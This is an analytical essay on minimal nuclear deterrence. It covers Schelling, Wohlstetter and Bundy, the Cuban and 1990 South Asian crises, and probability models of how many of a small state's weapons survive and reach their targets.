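# Minimal deterrence: how small nuclear arsenals constrain far stronger adversaries

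## What must a small nuclear arsenal do to deter a stronger state?

Minimal deterrence is the claim that a weak state needs only a few nuclear weapons to keep a far stronger one from attacking it, as long as some of those weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. Strategists also call it minimum or finite deterrence. The idea took shape in the United States in the late 1950s, and versions of it appear in the official doctrines of China and France. North Korea is the most lopsided case today. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile.

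A ratio of about sixty to one would decide an ordinary war. The case for minimal deterrence is that nuclear threats work differently, because a state can hurt an opponent it has no hope of defeating.

### Deterrence, defence and compellence

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them fear the consequences. The lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), citing the political scientist Glenn Snyder, distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial convinces an adversary that its attack would not succeed without unacceptable losses, for example by placing a strong army on the border. Deterrence by punishment threatens unbearable harm after an attack, whether or not the attack succeeds. A state with a handful of nuclear weapons could fire them at an invading army but would soon run out, so minimal deterrence relies almost entirely on punishment.

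Threatening punishment suits weak states because an enemy's greater strength does not cancel the harm they can inflict. Armies fight each other directly, so a state's military strength counts only in relation to its enemy's. The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted this with the power to hurt in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966): "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." A country whose capital is destroyed suffers that loss however it retaliates.

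Schelling noted that an adversary's ability to hit back does not reduce the physical harm a state can inflict, but may reduce its willingness to inflict it. This matters for small powers because a weak state that fires first at a nuclear superpower invites its own destruction, and both sides know it. Its threat is easiest to believe when it has little left to lose, for instance under nuclear attack or in an invasion meant to end its government. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly argued in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the balance of nerves, and that a stronger state runs the greatest risk when it threatens the weaker state's territory or the survival of its regime.

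Deterrence is also easier than making someone act, which Schelling called "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*. If one driver parks across the road, the driver who is still moving decides whether they collide. To make the parked car leave, the moving driver has to commit himself to crashing unless it does, and convince the other driver that he has. The target of a nuclear threat meant to compel may not believe it until the bomb has gone off, when the damage is already done. A small arsenal is therefore likely to be better at protecting what its owner already has than at extracting concessions.

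### Who strikes first, and at what

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack in a war. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy all or nearly all of the opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. A second strike is retaliation by a state that has suffered a first strike.

Strategists distinguish counterforce targeting, which aims at the opponent's nuclear forces, from countervalue targeting, which aims at its cities and economy. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, argued in *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962) that if Moscow attacked NATO, the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's military forces and spare its civilians. He soon played the idea down.

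A small nuclear power cannot destroy a far stronger state's nuclear forces, so it threatens cities instead. North Korea's 60 warheads, for example, could not cover the 400 silos for US land-based intercontinental missiles, and even if they could, missile submarines at sea would survive. The stronger state, meanwhile, has strong reason to target the small power's weapons.

The threatened harm must be unacceptable damage, meaning a loss that the stronger state's leaders would not accept for what they hope to gain. The amount therefore varies with the stakes. In the mid-1960s, Pentagon planners thought deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill roughly 20 to 30 per cent of its people and destroy half of its industry, by blast and radiation alone. Proponents of minimal deterrence think far less would be enough, particularly where the attacker stands to gain only a province or a change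 of government in a poor country. Leaders who think their own state's survival is at stake might accept much more damage.

### Ten bombs against ten thousand

A weak state need not match its opponent's numbers to deter it, though this reasoning can go wrong. Early in the missile age, the journalist Richard Rovere imagined that the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and that the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought aggression would still appeal only to a madman.

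Rovere's reasoning is sound for bombs that reach their targets. Ten hydrogen bombs dropped on ten cities do the same harm whether the country attacked owns a hundred warheads or ten thousand. The larger arsenal helps its owner only if it can destroy the ten bombers before they take off.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argues that a small arsenal must be able to survive an attack and then do more damage than the attacker would tolerate. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, disputed Rovere's example of ten bombers. He supposed that the bombers sat at ten separate bases, in shelters that only a direct hit could break. If the attacker had about a thousand missiles for each base, he put the chance of any one bomber surviving at around one in a million. He also doubted that ten bombs would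 be enough if they did get through, since even modest civil defence might keep the damage tolerable, and Russia had come through terrible losses before.

His first objection is the stronger one, but it depends on the attacker knowing where all ten bombers are. If the same ten bombs were on a submarine that the attacker could not find, the ten thousand missiles would have no target. The second objection is a guess about what Soviet leaders could bear, and no calculation can settle it. The weak state has to hide, harden or move its warheads so that the attacker can never count on destroying them all, but it still does not have to buy one for every enemy warhead.

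### The chain from attack to retaliation

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any force that has to strike back. The first is to operate in peacetime, year after year, within a budget the state can afford and without false alarms or accidents getting out of hand. The other five concern the attack and the response to it. Regrouping those five and adding the attacker's beliefs gives a chain of five conditions.

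1. Some weapons survive the first blow. Silos, movement, concealment and the open ocean all help. So does spreading weapons out, though Wohlstetter warned that an extra base costs its owner much more than the attacker pays to deliver one extra weapon against it.
2. Someone with the authority to retaliate is alive and decides to do so, and the order reaches the crews. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a paper of 1959, makes the requirement plain: the system of control has to survive the very attack that it exists to deter.
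3. The weapons work. Missiles launch, fly the whole distance and detonate close enough to the target to destroy it.
4. Enough of them get past fighters and interceptor missiles, and they do enough harm in spite of shelters and evacuation.
5. The attacker believed all of this before deciding whether to attack. Retaliation that comes as a surprise has already failed as deterrence.

A state can make up for losses at some of these steps by building more missiles, even if it expects to lose nine in ten. It can estimate how many it needs by multiplying the odds at each step. Extra missiles don't help if the attacker cuts the link between the leadership and the crews, because that makes every weapon useless at once. Wohlstetter worried more that the attacker could study the defender's performance at each step and put its effort into the weakest. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official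 who gave the 80,000 Hours interview alongside Winter-Levy, sorted the attacker's options into three: destroy the whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry the order, or build missile defences good enough to stop what is left.

Some states try to get round the first condition by planning to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy the missiles in their silos. China appears to be moving towards this. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. But a false alarm could start a war, and leaders have only minutes to judge whether an alarm is real.

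The fifth condition is in tension with the first, because a weak state protects its weapons by concealing them but must show enough for the adversary to take them seriously. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of the force, so a force with a hidden fault may still deter, while a sound force may not deter an attacker that wrongly believes it can find every weapon. Wohlstetter cautioned defenders against taking comfort from their own uncertainty, since an attacker is not deterred by the defender's ignorance of how accurate the attacker's missiles are. Schelling's account of coercion adds that the adversary must also believe it will be spared if it holds back. If its leaders expect the missiles to come anyway, they have a reason to strike first.

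### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Minimal deterrence is the view that the smallest force able to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation is enough. An early version came from the US Navy under Admiral Arleigh Burke. Documents in the National Security Archive's *How Much is Enough?* show the Navy arguing for a force of Polaris missile submarines that would threaten a "finite" list of Soviet cities, industries and command centres. One official account held that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, and that this was enough to destroy all of Russia. Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, asked why the country then needed other missiles and bombers, and by his own account was told that this was someone else's problem. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 comment on Wohlstetter's work in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave the Air Force supporters' reply. It argued that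 deterrent strength has to be overwhelming because the balance keeps changing, and a force that is just large enough this year may be too small once the opponent has more or better missiles.

Existential deterrence is the view, associated above all with the former US national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, that nuclear weapons deter simply because they exist and someone might use them in reply, whatever the doctrine or the balance of numbers. Believers in minimal deterrence still have to design a force that can survive an attack, which concerns believers in existential deterrence much less.

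Assured retaliation is a posture in which a state builds and operates its force so that some weapons, few or many, survive a first strike and can be fired back. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed, Wohlstetter described this capability as neither automatic, as believers in a stable balance of terror thought, nor easy, as the minimum deterrence school suggested.

Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two states could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. It requires much more than minimal deterrence does. McNamara wanted the United States to be unmistakably able to destroy an attacker "as a viable society", in the words of the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, and he settled on 1,000 land-based missiles to support that strategy. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, warns against confusing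 assured destruction with minimal deterrence. North Korea might be able to destroy one or more American cities. That threat could be plenty to deter an invasion, but losing those cities would not end the United States as a functioning society, so the two countries are not in a state of mutual assured destruction.

"Minimal" does not mean a particular number of warheads. The Chinese government says it keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level that national security requires, and it has said so while its arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads. Even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

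### The nine arsenals in January 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while "stored" warheads are in central storage and need some preparation before use. The military stockpile is the sum of the two, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. All figures are approximate, and question marks indicate the most uncertain ones.

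| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Source of doubt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Treaty data on deployed forces ended in February 2026 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 | US Strategic Command puts the stockpile at about 4,600 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 | Government no longer publishes numbers |
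| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 | Government ended disclosure in March 2026 and ordered an increase |
| China | 34? | 586? | 620 | 620 | Warheads on missiles in peacetime inferred partly from US claims |
| India | 12? | 178? | 190 | 190 | Possible occasional patrols by one armed submarine |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 | Little official data |
| North Korea | 0 | 60? | 60? | 60? | Enough fissile material for at least 90; number assembled in dispute |
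| Israel | 0 | 90? | 90? | 90? | Government does not acknowledge having weapons |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

Deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, which none of these columns shows. Britain, for example, has about 225 warheads, of which about 120 are operationally available for its missile submarines. Only one submarine is at sea at any given time, with about 40 warheads on board. An attacker that caught the rest of the fleet in port would still face those 40, provided it could not find the submarine and the order to fire got through. For a surprise attack, 40 is a better guide to British retaliation than 225. In a crisis that built up slowly, the navy might get a second submarine to sea and roughly double the number.

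Deployed warheads may not survive an attack. A warhead on a missile in a silo counts as deployed, but the attacker knows exactly where the silo is. A stored warhead might survive if the attacker does not know where it is or cannot reach it, but crews would then have to fit it to a missile during a nuclear war. Most Chinese warheads are in storage, so anyone who judged China's ability to retaliate by the 34 in the table could greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

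The number of warheads that would survive a first strike depends as much on the attacker as on the defender. It varies with how many accurate missiles the attacker has, how well it can locate the defender's weapons, and how much warning it gives. If the stronger state's sensors improve, the weaker state's deterrent can weaken even if its arsenal stays the same size.

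## Does merely possessing a few weapons deter?

McGeorge Bundy, the best-known believer in existential deterrence, claimed that the mere chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter. He served Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and took part in the Cuban missile crisis, which later writers have used to test his claim.

### Bundy's argument

Bundy argued in his 1969 essay "To Cap the Volcano" that the prospect of losing even one city is enough to deter a leader. He was urging the superpowers "to limit their extravagant contest in strategic weapons", a line quoted in Miller's *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*. Analysts at the time wrote of "acceptable" losses in the tens of millions, and Bundy thought they lived in an "unreal world". *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (2016), by the policy analyst Dallas Boyd, starts from Bundy's view that a decision that brought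 one hydrogen bomb on one of a leader's own cities "would be recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder". Bundy added that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in history, and that a hundred on a hundred cities was unthinkable.

McNamara remembered things the same way. In the Carnegie Council's *Arsenals of Folly*, the historian Richard Rhodes quotes him as saying that neither he nor the president would have accepted a decision that led to even one bomb falling on an American city. Yet his own planners set a far higher threshold for deterring Moscow. He may have thought Soviet leaders were harder to deter than he was, or he may have wanted a rule for deciding how many missiles to buy.

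The term "existential deterrence" comes from Bundy's essay "The Bishops and the Bomb", published in The New York Review of Books on 16 June 1983. The essay reviewed the American Catholic bishops' pastoral letter on war and peace and the report of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel on strategic forces. Bundy used the word "existential" to distinguish this kind of deterrence from any that rests on strategic theories or declared policies. He thought it came from the uncertainties of any resort to nuclear war. But he was writing about two superpowers with very large arsenals, and he assumed that plenty of weapons would remain usable after even the strongest attack. A state with a few dozen warheads can't assume that. The 1969 essay, in which one bomb is enough to deter, supports such a state's case better than the 1983 essay does.

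The two essays' combined argument has two premises. The first is that leaders dread even one nuclear explosion on their own soil more than they want almost anything they could gain by attacking. The second is that no attacker can be sure of preventing one, because it does not know how reliable and accurate its missiles will prove, how many enemy weapons they will miss, or whether the enemy will launch on warning. If both premises hold, neither the ratio of warheads nor the weaker state's doctrine matters much. Barnett's *What Deters?* (2001), a hostile account from the US Naval War College, concedes that the argument is attractive because it makes deterrence look stable and small forces look sufficient. Better sensors and missiles could reduce the attacker's uncertainty, but not leaders' dread of a nuclear explosion.

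### Why a small risk might be enough

Suppose the stronger state's leaders assign a value *G* to what they would gain from an attack and *L* to the loss of a city, and think there is a probability *p* that one weapon gets through. The attack is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. A 1 per cent risk cancels the gain if *L* is 100 times *G*, but the risk has to reach 50 per cent if *L* is only twice *G*. Bundy was in effect claiming that *L* is so large that *p* hardly matters. The calculation changes if the leaders expect to be attacked anyway.

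Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, extended this reasoning to small and poor states in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Leaders who start conventional wars often expect to win quickly and with few losses, and they are often wrong. The damage a nuclear weapon would do to a capital is obvious, so Waltz expected fewer such mistakes between nuclear powers. He thought a deterrent force had to meet three conditions: part of it must appear able to survive an attack, it must not need to be fired at the first alarm, and its owner must be able to prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. Once a state had met these conditions, he thought, extra warheads added little.

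Waltz also thought a small force would be easy to hide. Boyd quotes him asking why states couldn't hide bombs when everybody believes terrorists could. Scott Sagan, his opponent in a long debate, replied that military organisations, not perfectly rational states, look after nuclear weapons. Officers have their own routines and interests, and may leave a force exposed or badly guarded even when the country could afford to protect it.

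Even if a weak state can hide its weapons, it may not be willing to use them. If the stronger state destroyed most of the arsenal but spared the cities, firing what was left would invite it to destroy the cities too. South African officials had a similar worry in the 1970s and 1980s, when their country secretly built six nuclear bombs. According to Boyd, they planned to respond to a Soviet-backed invasion by revealing the weapons in stages and finally threatening to use them on the battlefield. They could not agree on what to do if the threat failed. One official thought they would have to surrender, because going further would be a "suicidal act". The case is evidence of the officials' doubts, but because no such invasion came, it provides little evidence of how Moscow would have reacted.

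Schelling's answer to this problem was "the threat that leaves something to chance," an idea from the early 1960s that runs through his *Arms and Influence*. Few people would believe a leader who promised to commit national suicide on purpose, but they might well believe that he could lose control of a crisis. A frightened commander could fire without orders, or someone could misread a radar screen. On this view, the weak state only has to convince its opponent that nobody can rule out retaliation.

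Boyd adds that commanders might fire on their own authority if a first strike cut them off from their leaders. They could do so only if they were able to fire without a code or order from the capital. A state that allows this runs a higher risk of accidental launch in peacetime.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove them. The figures below come from *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary that draws on McNamara and on Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former State Department official.

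| Strategic forces, October 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 156 | 44 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 144 | 97 |
| Long-range bombers | 1,300 | 155 |
| Warheads | over 6,000 | about 300 |

Other totals differ because they cover different weapons. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, puts the complete US stockpile at about 27,000 weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000. The Soviet Union was far behind on either count, but its 300 strategic warheads were not a tiny force, and its missiles and aircraft could also have devastated Western Europe.

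The Cuban deployment would have roughly doubled the Soviet missile force, but the United States could still have destroyed the Soviet Union in retaliation. On 16 October McNamara told Kennedy's advisers that the deployment did not change the strategic balance at all, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it changed the balance substantially. Kennedy remarked that it made little difference whether a missile that killed Americans came from the Soviet Union or from ninety miles away. He was troubled that he had publicly ruled the missiles out. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told the group, as quoted by Bernstein. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks.

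Veterans of the crisis and historians have disagreed over how much American nuclear superiority mattered. Bundy, McNamara and four other former officials said in a joint statement in 1982 that it had been insignificant, because both sides had forces that could survive and retaliate. They credited American conventional strength around Cuba. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the crisis, believed that nuclear superiority had helped force Khrushchev to retreat.

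Marc Trachtenberg's *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985) takes a position between them. Trachtenberg saw little sign that American leaders felt safe because they had more warheads. But he concluded that the balance had mattered, because the Americans alerted their forces and the Soviets held back from doing the same. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of key members of Kennedy's committee and finds that the Soviet ability to retaliate was a crucial predictor of what they chose. This fits Bundy's account of American leaders and is compatible with Trachtenberg's account of Soviet ones. Fear of retaliation may have restrained both sides, but the weaker side more.

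The outcome does not clearly support either camp. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet arsenal was not enough for him to keep the missiles in Cuba, but the United States did not use its superiority to attack. Lebow, a political scientist, reads Bundy's later history of nuclear decisions, *Danger and Survival*, as a record of leaders' "largely futile attempts to exploit these weapons for political purposes".

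Existential deterrence works only if the adversary knows the weapons exist. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Soviets already had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba when the blockade began, nearly 100 of them for short-range missiles. The Kennedy administration did not know this. American military leaders recommended an invasion, which would most likely have led Soviet troops to use those weapons.

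The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a better test of whether very small numbers deter. Kennedy considered a plan for a first strike after satellites revealed that the Soviet Union had only eight intercontinental missiles. Boyd reports that Kennedy was not confident of destroying them all, and that even this small force discouraged him. The Soviet Union also had bombers and weapons that could reach Europe, so the eight missiles were not the whole threat. Still, Kennedy did not strike, although the moment was about as favourable for a disarming strike as any American president would get for the rest of the Cold War.

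### India and Pakistan in 1990

India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and by the late 1980s Pakistan could probably build one. Neither seems to have kept assembled weapons ready for use. In the winter of 1989–90 an uprising against Indian rule broke out in Kashmir, and Pakistan supported the insurgents. Both countries moved troops, and the Indian prime minister, V. P. Singh, told his people to prepare psychologically for war. In May President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to Islamabad and New Delhi. The crisis passed without a war.

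The political scientist Devin Hagerty argued in *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia* (1995) that existential deterrence explains this. Each government believed that the other could quickly assemble a few bombs, and neither could be sure of preventing their use. Neither had deployed a nuclear force or published a doctrine for using one, so if Hagerty is right, the capability alone deterred them. Pakistan had also sent infiltrators into Kashmir in 1965, when neither country had the bomb, and that time a full-scale war followed.

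It is much harder to show that nuclear weapons prevented a war in 1990. American diplomats who had served in the region later said that neither army had finished preparing to attack. Gates warned the Pakistanis that they would lose a war, and his visit gave both governments an excuse to step back. They might have done so without any nuclear capability.

Accounts also differ on how ready the weapons were. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1993 that Pakistan had prepared nuclear weapons for delivery by aircraft, but officials from all three countries contested the story. If he was right, nuclear weapons may still have deterred India, but the crisis would not be an example of deterrence by unassembled weapons. Hagerty's explanation is plausible, but a single crisis that did not lead to war is weak evidence for a general rule.

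### What American leaders appear to fear

Because nuclear crises are rare, Boyd studied ordinary American security policy to work out how much nuclear damage the country's leaders would really risk. This approach applies the economic idea of "revealed preference", that people's purchases are a guide to what they want.

Boyd examined four kinds of policy: efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading, preventive war, missile defence and protection against nuclear terrorism. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared a nuclear programme that Iraq did not have. Supporters and critics of missile defence disagree about whether it works, but Boyd finds that both treat the loss of a single city as intolerable. The US government also helped install radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and put about 1,400 more at American ports.

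Boyd concludes that any state able to cause one nuclear explosion in an American city may be able to protect itself from nuclear coercion as well as nuclear attack. He goes further, noting that counterterrorism officials treat fissile material alone as a nuclear threat. By that standard, destroying every enemy missile would not remove the threat, because survivors could build a crude weapon from the remaining material and retaliate weeks or months later by some unconventional route. Boyd accepts that they might fail, or be too afraid of a second blow to try, but he thinks the possibility alone would deter leaders as cautious as America's.

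The weak point is inferring leaders' risk tolerance from their policies. Purchases reveal a preference when the buyer has to give something up, and a radiation detector costs very little compared with a city. Buying one shows that leaders think a nuclear attack would be terrible, but not that they would refuse a small risk of one when the stakes were high enough, for instance if they expected the enemy to attack first. Boyd replies to this objection that leaders could hardly hold two such different attitudes at once. But people often accept a risk in an emergency that they would pay to avoid on an ordinary day.

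The United States has also bought accurate missiles, stealth bombers and sensors that would be useful in a disarming strike. By the same method, those purchases would be evidence that its leaders might run the risk. Boyd answers that one of the two attitudes must be insincere, and he thinks the fear is real. Kennedy's hesitation in 1961 supports that choice better than the detectors do. Boyd also sees a danger that foreign leaders might reach the same conclusion and dismiss a serious American threat.

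### Opponents who might accept the damage

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, examined Bundy's theory in a 1988 article called "I Exist; Therefore I Deter?" In a passage that Barnett quotes, he called it "immensely seductive" and noted that it sets only negative criteria for a force, which should not be vulnerable, provocative, prone to accidents or disruptive of arms control. A force of any size, aimed at any target, could meet these criteria, so they are little help to a government deciding what to build. One reply is that Bundy was explaining why leaders hold back, not recommending a force. Another is that "not vulnerable" is already a demanding requirement for a poor country. But the second reply implies that merely possessing weapons is not enough, because they must also be hard to destroy.

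In *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001), the American strategist Keith Payne disputed the premise that dread of even a few nuclear weapons will deter any leader. He argued that leaders differ in what they value, what they know and how much risk they will take. A force that deters one leader may not deter another, so no fixed small number of weapons can be relied on to deter everyone. Fidel Castro was the kind of leader who worried Payne. During the missile crisis he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if it invaded Cuba, and he later said he had understood that Cuba would be destroyed.

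Barnett similarly criticizes what he calls mirror-imaging, assuming that opponents think as Americans do. Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War. In 1918 the new Soviet government signed away 34 per cent of its population and 54 per cent of its industry at Brest-Litovsk. Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence whom Boyd answers at length, argues that the Soviet declaration of war, not the atomic bombings, made Japan surrender. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that the possible loss of one city always deters. They point out that the governments that started both world wars risked more than that.

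Boyd replies that these critics have to go back seven decades for their evidence. A stronger reply is that most of their cases concern governments already at war, which suffered their losses over months or years, while Bundy was writing about leaders who can see the loss coming before they decide to attack. The outbreak of the two world wars is a fairer comparison. Waltz gives the best answer to it, which is that leaders who hope for a quick victory can persuade themselves that the worst will not happen, and that this is harder to do when the other side has nuclear weapons. Brest-Litovsk hardly fits, since the Soviets gave up territory to end a war they were losing.

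The objections are weaker when the stronger state is the United States. Barnett accepts that five or ten nuclear explosions might well be enough to deter Washington. He worries that a small American force would not deter Iraq, Libya or North Korea and could not protect American allies. A weak state trying to deter an American invasion has neither problem. If its main enemy is some other power, it needs to know what that government values and how it takes risks. Payne's argument does not justify any particular larger arsenal, because if ten surviving weapons might not deter a reckless leader, a hundred might not either.

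Barnett also makes the more practical objection that opponents of any kind will be tempted to look for a way to neutralise a small arsenal, because they would gain so much by succeeding. A government that would never try to track down a thousand missiles might try to track down ten.

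## How many weapons must survive and arrive?

Whether a stronger state gives in to that temptation depends largely on how many of the weaker state's weapons it thinks would survive its attack and reach their targets. The weaker state has to make the same estimate when it decides how many to build. The calculation is simple, but nobody knows the values that go into it, and the result can be badly misleading when a single fault could stop every weapon.

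### The arrival formula

Suppose a state has *N* weapons ready to fire. Let *s* be the chance that any one of them survives the first strike, *r* the chance that a survivor works, and *q* the chance that a working weapon gets past the defences. The average number of arrivals is then

*N* × *s* × *r* × *q*

The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum that McNamara prepared for President Johnson in late 1964, uses the same three rates and adds a fourth, the alert rate, or the share of the force able to fire immediately.

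A state that hopes to deter with a single explosion needs a different figure, the chance that at least one weapon arrives. Each weapon fails with probability 1 − *srq*. If the failures are independent, so that losing one weapon does not change the odds for the rest, all of them fail with probability (1 − *srq*)^*N*. The chance of at least one arrival is

1 − (1 − *srq*)^*N*

If *s* = 0.1, *r* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, each weapon has a 4 per cent chance of arriving. These values are invented, though the political scientist Wu Riqiang has made estimates of this kind for China. With twenty weapons, an average of 0.8 arrive, and the chance of at least one arriving is 56 per cent. With sixty, the average is 2.4 and the chance is 91 per cent. With either arsenal, the attacker would probably be hit even after destroying nine weapons in ten on the ground and shooting down half of those that survive and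 work.

The weaker state needs 74 weapons for a 95 per cent chance that at least one arrives, and 113 for a 99 per cent chance. It could protect its weapons better instead of building more. If the survival probability *s* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 36 weapons are enough for a 95 per cent chance. Hiding weapons could reduce the number needed the most, because survival could in principle rise tenfold, while reliability is already 0.8 and can rise by at most a quarter.

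*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, estimated the cost of survival by comparing Minuteman II missiles in silos with Polaris A-3 missiles on submarines. The figures are ten-year costs per thousand pounds of payload, in millions of dollars.

| | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the inventory | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| On alert and reliable | 6.2 | 31.8 |
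| Also surviving a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Also surviving a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

The Minuteman column implies that about 90 per cent of the ready missiles would survive the light attack and only 10 per cent the heavy one. The Polaris figure is the same for both attacks because McNamara expected the submarines at sea to survive either. Payload in silos cost less than a third as much to own as payload on submarines, but after a heavy attack each surviving pound of it would have cost twice as much as a surviving pound on submarines.

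### When weapons fail together

Real weapons rarely fail independently. Suppose a state puts all twenty of its missiles on one submarine, which has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and the other values stay the same. The average number of arrivals is still 0.8, but the chance that at least one missile arrives drops from 56 per cent to about 10 per cent, because all twenty are lost if the submarine is destroyed. If it survives, about eight missiles arrive on average.

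Weapons in different places can also share a weakness. Every warhead may contain the same faulty part, or every crew may wait for an order over the same radio link. A leader who loses his nerve also holds back the whole force. If there is a 30 per cent chance that such a weakness stops every weapon, the chance that any weapon arrives cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many the state builds.

The natural remedy is to own two types of weapon that do not share the weakness. In the last column below, the state splits its force equally between two such types, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of complete failure. The other values are unchanged.

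| Weapons | Failures independent | One type, 30% shared risk | Two types, separate 30% risks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 56% | 39% | 41% |
| 60 | 91% | 64% | 74% |
| 120 | 99% | 69% | 87% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% | 91% |

Diversifying a force can help more than enlarging it, but only once the force has reached a certain size. With sixty weapons of one type, splitting them into two types raises the chance that at least one arrives from 64 to 74 per cent, while doubling the force to 120 raises it only to 69. With twenty weapons, splitting them adds two percentage points, while doubling them would add about seventeen. A very poor nuclear state therefore has some reason to build more of the missile it already knows how to make, and to diversify later. The gain from diversifying disappears if both types depend on one command link.

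According to the Department of Defense memorandum, variety also helps because a very good defence against one kind of weapon has limited value if the enemy can attack with another. Soviet planners did not know which targets American bombers would attack, so they had to defend all of them. This took 500,000 men and the equivalent of $6–8 billion a year, and Department of Defense analysts thought that defending against a small bomber force would cost about as much as defending against a large one. McNamara still refused to buy a new bomber as insurance against a failure of the missiles, because he already had two kinds of missile he trusted and the bomber would have cost $8.9–11.5 billion over five years.

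### How good does a first strike have to be?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, provides a way to turn these probabilities into a decision. The paper is mainly about competition to build advanced AI, and it uses a nuclear standoff as a contrast. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds completely, *V* the value of the prize, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of attacking, which it pays either way. If waiting is worth nothing, an attack pays when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* is greater than zero. Rearranged, the prize has to be worth more than

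*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

This is a stricter version of the earlier comparison between *G* and *p* × *L*, because the attacker now wins the prize only if no weapon gets through.

If *I* is zero and *D* is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 111 when π is 0.90, but only more than 10 when π is 0.99. The strike is just nine percentage points more likely to succeed, but the required prize is much smaller because the risk of disaster has fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred. A weak state is therefore in most danger when its opponent's first strike improves from good to nearly perfect.

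The sixty weapons in the first example are nowhere near that point. They leave the attacker a 9 per cent chance of complete success, so the prize would have to be worth more than ten times the damage. If the attacker also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that one weakness will disable the whole force, its chance of success rises to 36 per cent and the value the prize must exceed falls from about 10,600 to about 1,800, which is still more than the damage.

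The formula leaves out fear, among other things. Tan assumes that a government that waits is safe, but in a crisis the government may not believe this. Suppose the attacker believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the weaker state will fire first and do the same 1,000 of damage. The expected damage from waiting is then 100, the same as from a strike that is 90 per cent likely to succeed. The threshold drops from 111 to zero, and the attacker might strike only to remove the threat.

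The formula also uses the same damage value whether one warhead gets through or forty. A strike that misses a single weapon counts as a failure, but it has probably made the retaliation much smaller. If the surviving weapon would do 200 of damage instead of 1,000, the threshold at π = 0.90 falls from 111 to 22. Attackers who would accept a nearly complete success are therefore harder to deter than the formula implies.

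Doubt about intelligence helps the weaker state. Suppose a general tells his president that a strike has a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that the intelligence behind this figure is wrong and the strike will fail. The president would then put the chance of success at about 89 per cent, which raises the threshold back to 122. Bundy's argument from uncertainty is, in effect, that no sensible president would ever put that doubt at zero.

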